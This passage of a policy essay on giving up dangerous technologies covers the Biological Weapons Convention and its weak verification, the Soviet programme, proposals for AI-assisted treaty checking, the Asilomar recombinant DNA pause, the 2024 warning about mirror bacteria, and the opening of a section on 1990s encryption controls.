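The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. By the late 1960s the Army had stocks, laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a factory in Arkansas. Public opinion turned against this work after thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve agent test in Utah in 1968, and President Richard Nixon ordered a review soon after taking office. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

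Officials doubted that the weapons were useful. An infected soldier can keep fighting for days before falling ill, so a commander could not use disease to win a battle. Wind could carry an agent the wrong way, and a contagious one might spread back to the army that released it. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had nuclear weapons, which already deterred the attacks that biological weapons might have deterred.

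The limited military value of biological weapons was only part of the case for renouncing them. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could affect a very large area, which made some advisers more anxious to give them up. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that a country with a nuclear arsenal had the least to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Very few countries could afford a hydrogen bomb, but many could afford to copy a germ weapon, the danger that Joy later emphasised.

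Both reasons made biological weapons easy to give up. American generals had little use for them, and the United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons and continued to study dangerous germs for defence. Workers destroyed the stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. Nobody outside the government checked compliance, and in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small quantity of toxin in spite of the President's order.

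Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He hoped that the American example would "contribute to an atmosphere of peace and understanding between nations" (statement quoted in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a 2026 article on the disarmament blog The Trench).

### A treaty that depends on purpose

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The parties also give up weapons and equipment for delivering such agents, promise not to help anyone else acquire them, and must forbid the same activities on their own territory. The text doesn't list research among the forbidden acts. It doesn't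 list the use of biological weapons either, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned it.

Lawyers call the wording about peaceful purposes the general purpose criterion. Because of it, the parties don't have to list forbidden germs, and the ban also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. But the same germ may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. A state may keep a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, and may study how an attack would work in order to defend against one. Anyone checking whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty therefore has to establish both what its staff are doing and why.

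The treaty provides no inspectors to check whether parties comply. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. American officials accepted this partly because the United States had given up its own weapons anyway, so even an unenforceable promise from Moscow seemed better than none. Since the late 1980s the parties have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many never send one, and no one has the authority to check those that arrive. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes the result as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

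### The Soviet programme

Within two years of signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. It gave the military's existing biological weapons programme a civilian cover and a supply of trained scientists. Historians estimate that the combined workforce numbered up to about 60,000 people at its peak, across dozens of institutes and factories. The programme continued for nearly twenty years after the signing, although the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians.

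The first public evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. For years Meselson thought the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city to interview families and map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line. In 1994 the team published its conclusion that the anthrax had come through the air from the military site. A fairly simple investigation on the spot had settled a question that Meselson, though well informed, had misjudged from a distance.

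Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits that year, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and the Russian military never opened its main biological laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has said publicly that it believes Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

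Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed that the American renunciation was a trick until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found buildings that had plainly stood unused for years. He emigrated to the United States the next year and later wrote a memoir about the Soviet programme. The United States had kept its promise for two decades without any way to prove it, and at least some Soviet scientists had justified their own work by citing an imagined American programme. Besides exposing violations, inspections can therefore help a compliant government show that it has kept its word.

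### The protocol that the United States rejected

The Soviet revelations, and the discovery of an Iraqi programme after the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded many governments that the treaty needed inspectors. Negotiators began work on a legally binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required each party to declare its biodefence programmes, its laboratories for the most dangerous germs and some of its vaccine and other production plants. Staff of a new international organisation would have visited some of the declared sites to encourage accurate declarations. If one party accused another of a violation, the organisation could have sent investigators to a suspect site or the place of an unusual outbreak.

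On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft and that no redrafting would fix it. The talks ran by consensus, so they stopped. The American government thought the visits were too weak to catch a violator, yet intrusive enough to harm companies and expose American biodefence secrets. It also feared that the protocol would undermine export controls on biological equipment.

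The worry about commercial secrets was partly justified. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe it has spent years improving, and a visitor who left with a trace of it could grow more. Knowledge of how a firm runs its fermenters can be worth as much. Supporters of the protocol replied that the draft let a company cover equipment, refuse samples and restrict where visitors went, and that chemical companies had accepted inspectors on similar terms since 1997. But these restrictions would also have helped a dishonest company hide violations, so the negotiators could not do more to protect secrets without adding to the complaint that the protocol was too weak.

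The difficulty of telling forbidden work from permitted work is a harder objection to answer. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason. Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that staff can clean a biological site quickly. A visitor might therefore find a spotless vaccine plant and report nothing wrong, which would make a violator look compliant. The draft's defenders hoped that visitors, though unable to read intentions, would notice contradictions created by a false declaration, such as a vaccine plant that sold no vaccine or a laboratory whose staff could not explain their equipment. A cheat would then have to keep a consistent story through repeated visits, which is harder than staying silent.

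The American government's own biodefence work gave it a further reason for caution. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials regarded both projects as defensive and therefore legal. Visitors from a suspicious country might have disagreed, and neither side could have proved its point, because legality under the treaty depended on the purpose of the work.

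The protocol might have exposed only part of a programme like the Soviet one. Biopreparat's institutes were large and would have been hard to leave out of a declaration, but the military laboratories would probably have resisted investigators as they did in the 1990s. The protocol seems more likely to have made cheating harder than to have stopped a determined great power. The United States rejected it, which left the treaty without that obstacle to cheating.

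### Why chemical weapons are easier to check

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation has a staff of about 500, while the biological treaty has a support office of a few people in Geneva. The convention has 193 parties, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) by the Russian state news agency TASS. Governments declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. Inspectors also routinely visit civilian factories.

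The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Violations are easier to detect than those of the biological weapons ban, mainly because of the quantities involved. An army needs tonnes of chemicals to fight with, and these take up space and require large amounts of particular ingredients. Inspectors can compare what a factory bought with what it sold and ask about the gap. A biologist can grow a new stock from a tiny sample, so a violator can destroy a stockpile before an inspection and regrow it afterwards. The most dangerous germs also occur in nature or in ordinary medical laboratories, whereas the main nerve agents have almost no civilian use.

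Iraq showed that inspection can work in biology under exceptional conditions. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors could search almost anywhere in the country and return as often as they liked. They obtained suppliers' records showing that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 the government admitted to an offensive programme. The foreign suppliers were a chokepoint, but nobody used it at the time of the sales. The inspectors also needed four years and powers that no state would grant voluntarily, which the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

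Inspectors have not prevented every violation of the chemical treaty either. They certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, but in March 2018 assassins used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in England. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026 on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the suspected poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, gave up a large declared stock under supervision, and later used chemical weapons again. Inspectors are good at confirming that a government has destroyed the stock it declares, but they are much less able to find a small quantity that it hides.

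### The working group on compliance

Attempts to strengthen the biological treaty mostly stalled after 2001, and accusations of violations went unresolved. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate biological laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support, but only China voted with it. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of violating the treaty through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. He offered no documentary evidence. Without agreed inspectors, no neutral body can clear an accused government, so accusers run little risk of an authoritative finding that the charge was false.

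In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff at NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists seven topics for the group, including compliance, scientific developments, and help for countries that suffer an attack. The group, which can act only by consensus, failed to finish its report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting where the report was due.

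According to The Trench, the draft report would set up another working group, open to all parties, to develop measures for checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. The report would not create inspectors. Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by the end of the August 2026 session the delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. This included nearly all of the list of verification topics for the new group. The percentage overstates the progress, because any party can still withdraw its consent until all of them accept the whole document. American delegates raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". Countries that import biological equipment still disagreed with exporters that want to refuse sales on security grounds. Iran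 and Russia had objected to the draft in recent sessions.

The group's last session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues before a conference of all parties in 2027. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. As of 5 December, the four-year effort has produced a nearly complete draft but no new way to check whether countries are complying.

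### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, since the United States had avoided the subject of verification for more than two decades. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He urged supporters of the treaty to treat the speech as a political opportunity, whatever the proposal's technical merits, but noted in early December that the administration had taken no further action.

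More than fourteen months after Trump's speech, the United States has presented no public design for the system. The Trench points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and that the White House published no plan. On 15 December American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and detect outbreaks. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The American delegation submitted no working paper. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper before it came from Iran and dealt with attacks on medical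 facilities.

NTI welcomed Trump's announcement and recommended using AI to find signs of illicit weapons work. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could combine the annual declarations with publications, commercial records and other open sources in many languages to build a picture of a country's biological activities without a visit. This would avoid the dispute over access to laboratories, and could reveal the contradictions that negotiators in the 1990s had hoped visits would uncover.

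Because violations are rare, even an accurate detection system could flag mostly innocent laboratories. Suppose that the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, of which ten do forbidden work, and that an AI system detects nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one per cent of the others. It would flag about 109 laboratories, about 100 of them innocent. Inspectors would then have to visit all 109, so they would still need access. Acting on remote evidence alone can go badly wrong. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with missiles, largely because a soil sample seemed to link it to chemical weapons, and the American government never published convincing proof.

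Remote analysis also doesn't require the consent of the country being checked. A program that tracks everything biologists publish and buy would examine many thousands of people whom nobody suspects. If the parties jointly chose the data and could see how the program reached its results, it would still be a form of verification. If one country ran it alone, the others would have reason to call it surveillance and little reason to trust its findings.

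### Did the renunciation succeed?

The Soviet programme is strong evidence that relinquishment failed because nobody monitored compliance. The Soviet government signed the treaty, broke it on an enormous scale, and kept most of the details secret until an insider defected. Its leaders may have found the treaty useful, since rivals that kept their word would have no comparable weapons. Joy listed the treaty among his hopeful precedents a year after Alibek published his memoir of the programme.

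In CBW Events, Guthrie takes the more favourable view that the treaty played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely over the past half-century as many commentators had feared. No government now claims a right to have such weapons, and those that built them after 1975 hid the work. The norm seems to have made the weapons less useful even to governments that broke it, because a government that denies having a programme cannot train troops openly or threaten an enemy with the weapons.

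Another, less flattering explanation for the restraint is that governments gave up something they did not much want. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that these weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and may well infect the attacker. Britain's history fits this explanation, since it dropped its offensive programme in the 1950s, long before the treaty, as it acquired nuclear weapons. The Soviet history fits it less well, because a government with thousands of nuclear warheads still thought biological weapons worth two decades of effort.

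The norm against biological weapons and the weapons' defects probably worked together. Most governments saw little military value in disease, so modest shame and legal pressure were enough to deter them. The same pressure did not restrain a government that wanted the weapons badly, and only inspectors with real powers might have done so. The American renunciation succeeded in ending a large programme with little sacrifice and no loss of privacy. It is a weaker precedent for Joy's proposal, because he wanted people to give up technologies with great commercial value, which they would have much stronger reasons to keep.

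The treaty is also a promise among states, whereas Joy feared individuals and small groups. It requires governments to outlaw private biological weapons, but a norm does little to restrain people who have rejected ordinary morality. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried repeatedly to spread disease in and around Tokyo. These attempts failed because the cult could not make an effective weapon; the police did not stop them, and no inspector was looking for them. Joy expected progress in biology to remove that technical barrier.

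## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: pauses called by biologists

Much of the progress in biology that worried Joy began with recombinant DNA, genetic material assembled from more than one source, often different species. In July 1974, about a year after researchers first got such DNA to work in living bacteria, some of them asked colleagues around the world to stop part of the research. In December 2024, another group of biologists asked for a halt to work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Both requests came from people in the field, before anyone had been harmed and without a government order.

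### Berg's experiment and the 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in the laboratory and that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not intended to put the DNA into bacteria, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off.

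By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the bacteria copied as they multiplied. Scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of such experiments, and the Academy asked Paul Berg for advice.

Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, replied with an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways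 to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would suffer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and they called for an international meeting.

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known violation of the voluntary pause, although nobody had the job of checking compliance. A secret breach is possible but would have had little point, since scientists earn credit for experiments by publishing them, and publication would have exposed the offender. The field was also small enough that most of its leading figures knew one another. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they worried about the hazard, and later also because they saw that a breach could lose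 them public trust and endanger the research.

### Matching containment to risk at Asilomar

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

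*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. For minimal-risk work, staff would follow the rules of an ordinary clinical laboratory, such as not eating or smoking at the bench. For low-risk work, they would also stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, then a common habit. Moderate-risk work would require gloves and rooms at negative pressure, so that air flowed in when a door opened. High-risk laboratories would have airlocks, compulsory showers and equipment to treat waste and exhaust air.

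The participants put even more weight on biological containment, using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Weakened bacteria die even if a technician drops the flask, so this protection depends less on careful handling. The participants assigned experiments to containment levels partly by guesswork. They required moderate-risk containment for DNA from mammals and birds, because it might contain viruses able to infect people, but only low-risk containment for most DNA from cold-blooded animals. A few experiments stayed on hold, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

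The participants called the first estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive", and wanted the standards to start at their strictest and change with experience. This was a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because researchers working under strict rules have a strong incentive to gather the evidence that would justify relaxing them.

### The NIH guidelines and their enforcement

In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3 researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

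NIH funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States, so it could enforce its guidelines by cutting off funding to laboratories that broke them. Members of Congress proposed stronger measures, from a total moratorium to licences for laboratories, but none became law. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded and that most companies chose to follow them. Committees at each university reviewed experiments, and some towns and states passed their own rules.

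Cook-Deegan describes three cases that tested this system. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH's advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe. NIH had no formal agreement on file for Charles Thomas's experiments at Harvard, but investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules. The only deliberate violation came in 1980, when Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

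A journalist exposed the San Francisco case, and an environmental group found the gap in Harvard's paperwork through a public records request. The system therefore relied on public records, rival laboratories and the press, with very little inspection. The Asilomar statement had recommended periodic health checks, including blood tests, for laboratory staff, and this was the closest the scheme came to monitoring individuals. The staff had chosen to work with the organisms and benefited from the tests, and nobody monitored the general public.

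NIH soon relaxed the guidelines. It revised them in 1978, lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80 per cent of studies. Earlier that year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making all the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory at institutions with NIH funding.

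By then many scientists believed they had exaggerated the danger. Strict containment might explain the absence of accidents in the late 1970s, but no outbreak followed after the rules were relaxed either. According to Distillations, James Watson, who had also signed the letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The voluntary pause set research back little, because it lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. The guidelines that followed probably set it back more. Two European groups gained about a year's lead on American laboratories while the rules forbade Americans to copy genes of the hepatitis B virus. Berg thought the early caution had helped the technology succeed by giving scientists a common set of rules and calming the public.

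### What the Asilomar meeting left out

Critics of Asilomar complain that it ignored deliberate misuse. The summary statement covers infected laboratory workers and escaped organisms, but not anyone who might want to make a dangerous germ. Berg replied that a short meeting had to concentrate on the immediate problem, and that other issues could wait until people could assess them.

In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against this because the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. The committee was right about the law, but the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the treaty at the time. A ban in the American guidelines would not have stopped Soviet laboratories, so the omission probably made little difference. The episode still shows that the Asilomar model, which works for scientists who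 want to avoid accidents, cannot stop people who intend to cause harm.

The other complaint is that biologists decided for everyone. A few lawyers attended the meeting, along with 16 journalists who promised to publish nothing until it was over. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute, describes five years of "recriminations and anxiety" afterwards, with angry public meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. In March 1977 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went to a symposium on the subject in Washington to protest that nobody had invited him and to ask who would control the research.

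Defenders of the meeting can fairly answer that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, in public, and that researchers keen to resume might not have waited for a wider debate to finish. But Cambridge's experience weakens the argument that laypeople would have got in the way. The city set up a review board of nine residents with no expertise in the field, who listened to scientists on both sides for several months and recommended rules much like those of NIH. NIH's own committee gained 14 new members in December 1978, six of whom were not biologists.

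### Why mirror bacteria might escape control

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, which no one has made, every such molecule would have the opposite form.

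Biologists were once enthusiastic about mirror life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms would be safe to experiment with because they could not interact with ordinary life. Factories could also use them to make chemicals without the risk of natural viruses infecting the vats.

The same isolation is now the main reason for alarm. The immune system recognises many germs by the shape of their molecules and breaks them down with enzymes that fit natural proteins, so it might overlook mirror bacteria or fail to destroy them. Animals and plants also rely on defences that recognise shapes. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not multiply inside mirror ones, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. A hardy mirror bacterium that escaped could therefore spread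 widely with few natural enemies.

Mirror bacteria would also have disadvantages. They would find less food because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, although some simple nutrients have no handedness. British government advisers have also observed that a mirror structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. This casts some doubt on the danger but offers little reassurance, because a germ does not need to be good at infection if nothing resists it. For example, bacteria that are harmless to healthy people can kill patients whose immune systems have failed.

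### The warning of December 2024

On 12 December 2024 *Science* published a warning by 38 scientists, with a supporting technical report of 299 pages. The group included Nobel laureates, the synthetic-cell pioneer Craig Venter, and specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Several had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the lead author, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the work.

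The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* estimated that the ability to create them was "at least a decade away", a phrase repeated in JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), and would require large investment and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would not pose severe dangers, and asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them. They also called for a broad discussion with policymakers and the public and, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* (2024), for more research into the risks.

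This call differs from the 1974 letter in how it might end. Biologists could test the hazards of recombinant DNA by experimenting with weakened bacteria in strong containment, and within a few years they had enough evidence to relax the rules. They cannot test a mirror bacterium without making one. They can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but this would give only indirect evidence about a whole organism. According to notes from a British expert meeting in January 2025, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". The proposed pause has a stated end condition, but that condition may be impossible to meet safely, in which case the pause would amount to permanent relinquishment.

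### Meetings, endorsements and dissent

The warning quickly influenced scientific and official opinion. The British meeting, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, took place within weeks. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists further meetings in 2025, including a workshop on international governance in May, a conference in Paris in June and a technical workshop in Manchester in September. Germany's central commission for biological safety endorsed the warning's recommendations that September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee mentioned the risks in a report. The British experts noted that existing disease monitoring could not detect mirror life. The luminescence paper therefore proposes an optical test for use if somebody makes mirror organisms anyway.

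Some of those who issued the warning later wrote in Think Global Health that other researchers, funders and policymakers had joined them in stating that mirror life "should not be created" without convincing evidence of safety. They added that self-restraint by scientists was not enough and that governments should turn it into lasting policy, since a determined wrongdoer would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible.

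In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread past natural barriers with potentially catastrophic results. kz24.news reports this warning and a July strategy from the research organisation RAND that aimed to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. Specialists met again at the National University of Singapore on 28 September. None of these statements binds laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover mirror bacteria made as weapons, but a laboratory that made them out of curiosity could claim a peaceful purpose.

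Few people openly support making mirror bacteria soon. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at Venter's institute, said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed it was "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). People disagree mostly about how certain the danger is and how much related research to restrict. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objects that discussion has focused on the dangers, and argues that mirror bacteria also offer exciting opportunities. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) weighed the benefits against the risks using a method they had developed for experiments on dangerous viruses. They concluded that mirror molecules were worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms "currently far outweigh the benefits", which leaves open that better evidence could change the answer.

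The dissenters are right that the evidence is indirect, and the history of recombinant DNA shows that eminent biologists can overestimate a hazard. But wrongly ignoring the warning could do far more harm than wrongly heeding it, because there may be no way to recall mirror bacteria, and they have few urgent uses that humanity would miss.

### What makes a voluntary pause workable

A voluntary pause is easier to keep when few laboratories can do the work. The inventors of recombinant DNA were among those who called for the 1974 pause, and anyone else who wanted to use the technique had to learn a new and difficult craft. No laboratory can currently create mirror life. That will change if the methods become cheaper, and a promise among today's specialists does not bind people who enter the field in 2040.

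A pause is also easier to maintain when the funders are known, because they can refuse money without searching anyone's laboratory. NIH had this power over American universities, but companies were free to ignore it. Making a mirror bacterium would take large sums over many years, which few organisations could provide, so a handful of refusals could stop most attempts. Refusing funds works less well against a rich state that hides its spending, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

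The two cases differ most in what scientists had to give up. In 1974 biologists could already see important uses for recombinant DNA, and within four years of the letter researchers had used it to make human insulin in bacteria. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. He compares the pause to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. A long halt to all recombinant DNA research would probably have failed. Biologists can give up mirror bacteria more easily because most of the medical benefits they hope for come from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

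The greatest advantage of the mirror life warning may be its lead time. Berg's committee was writing about experiments that laboratories were ready to do, so it had to ask for an immediate stop and work out the rules afterwards. The scientists who warned about mirror life estimated that it was at least ten years away, and *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that a speaker at a Tokyo symposium estimated 10 to 30 years. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and no laboratory has to abandon a working organism. But people can easily put off dealing with a distant danger, and progress may be faster than expected. The Straits Times reports that advances in AI and synthetic biology are bringing mirror life closer.

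These conditions are unusual. None of them holds when a technology is already profitable, cheap and widespread, so the success of a biologists' pause is weak evidence that a pause would work elsewhere.

### The line between mirror molecules and mirror cells

The proposal to ban mirror cells but allow mirror molecules tests Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment in practice, in the field where his safeguard for nanotechnology could not work. Mirror molecules are attractive as medicines because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, so a dose may last longer, and because they tend not to provoke an immune reaction. A mirror drug cannot multiply, so if it proves harmful, doctors can stop prescribing it.

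Mirror molecules are easy to tell apart from a mirror cell, but the research between them is continuous. Chemists already make short mirror proteins, pieces of mirror DNA and mirror versions of some enzymes. A later step would be a mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to build its proteins. It could produce long mirror proteins for medicine far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also give researchers one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to obtain. Each step has a legitimate purpose of its own, and no single experiment has to look like an attempt to create life.

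A ban only on making living mirror cells would preserve nearly all the useful research. It would also let scientists develop and publish every component, and people who had never agreed to the ban might then be able to take the last step. Stopping before the mirror ribosome would leave a much wider margin of safety. It would mean giving up some medicines that depend on large mirror proteins, though chemists could still make the smaller molecules without a ribosome. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror-image molecules.

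The case for drawing the line earlier is stronger if the last step would be short, which nobody yet knows. Assembling a living cell from separate parts is very difficult even with natural molecules, which favours waiting. But a solution for natural cells would probably help with mirror cells too, and a rule that looked generous in 2026 could then leave little time to react. The line may therefore have to be revised as ordinary synthetic biology advances, as well as mirror chemistry, much as NIH revised its guidelines, except that the rules would become stricter rather than looser.

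Wherever governments draw the line, they would have some means of enforcing it without monitoring biologists in general. Mirror DNA and most mirror amino acids do not occur naturally in quantity, so a laboratory has to buy them or make them with specialised chemistry. The Straits Times article recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and *The Economist* has called for controls on orders of unusual biochemical ingredients. A supplier could ask a customer why they wanted a large order of mirror components. Screening would work best while such orders are rare, because a large market in mirror medicines would give many more customers a legitimate reason to place them.

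## Strong encryption: a technology governments tried to restrict and then accepted

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s the American government tried to stop companies from exporting strong encryption, and to keep spare keys to the encryption that people used inside the country. By early 2000 it had abandoned most of this effort. Strong encryption lacked most of the features that helped biologists maintain their pauses. It was cheap and immediately useful, companies were eager to sell it, and anyone with a copy of the program could send it abroad in seconds.

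### What public-key encryption does

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed the same key, so they first had to find a safe way to share it. Public-key encryption removed this need. As the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains, each user has a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. This lets strangers communicate securely, as an online shop and its customers must.

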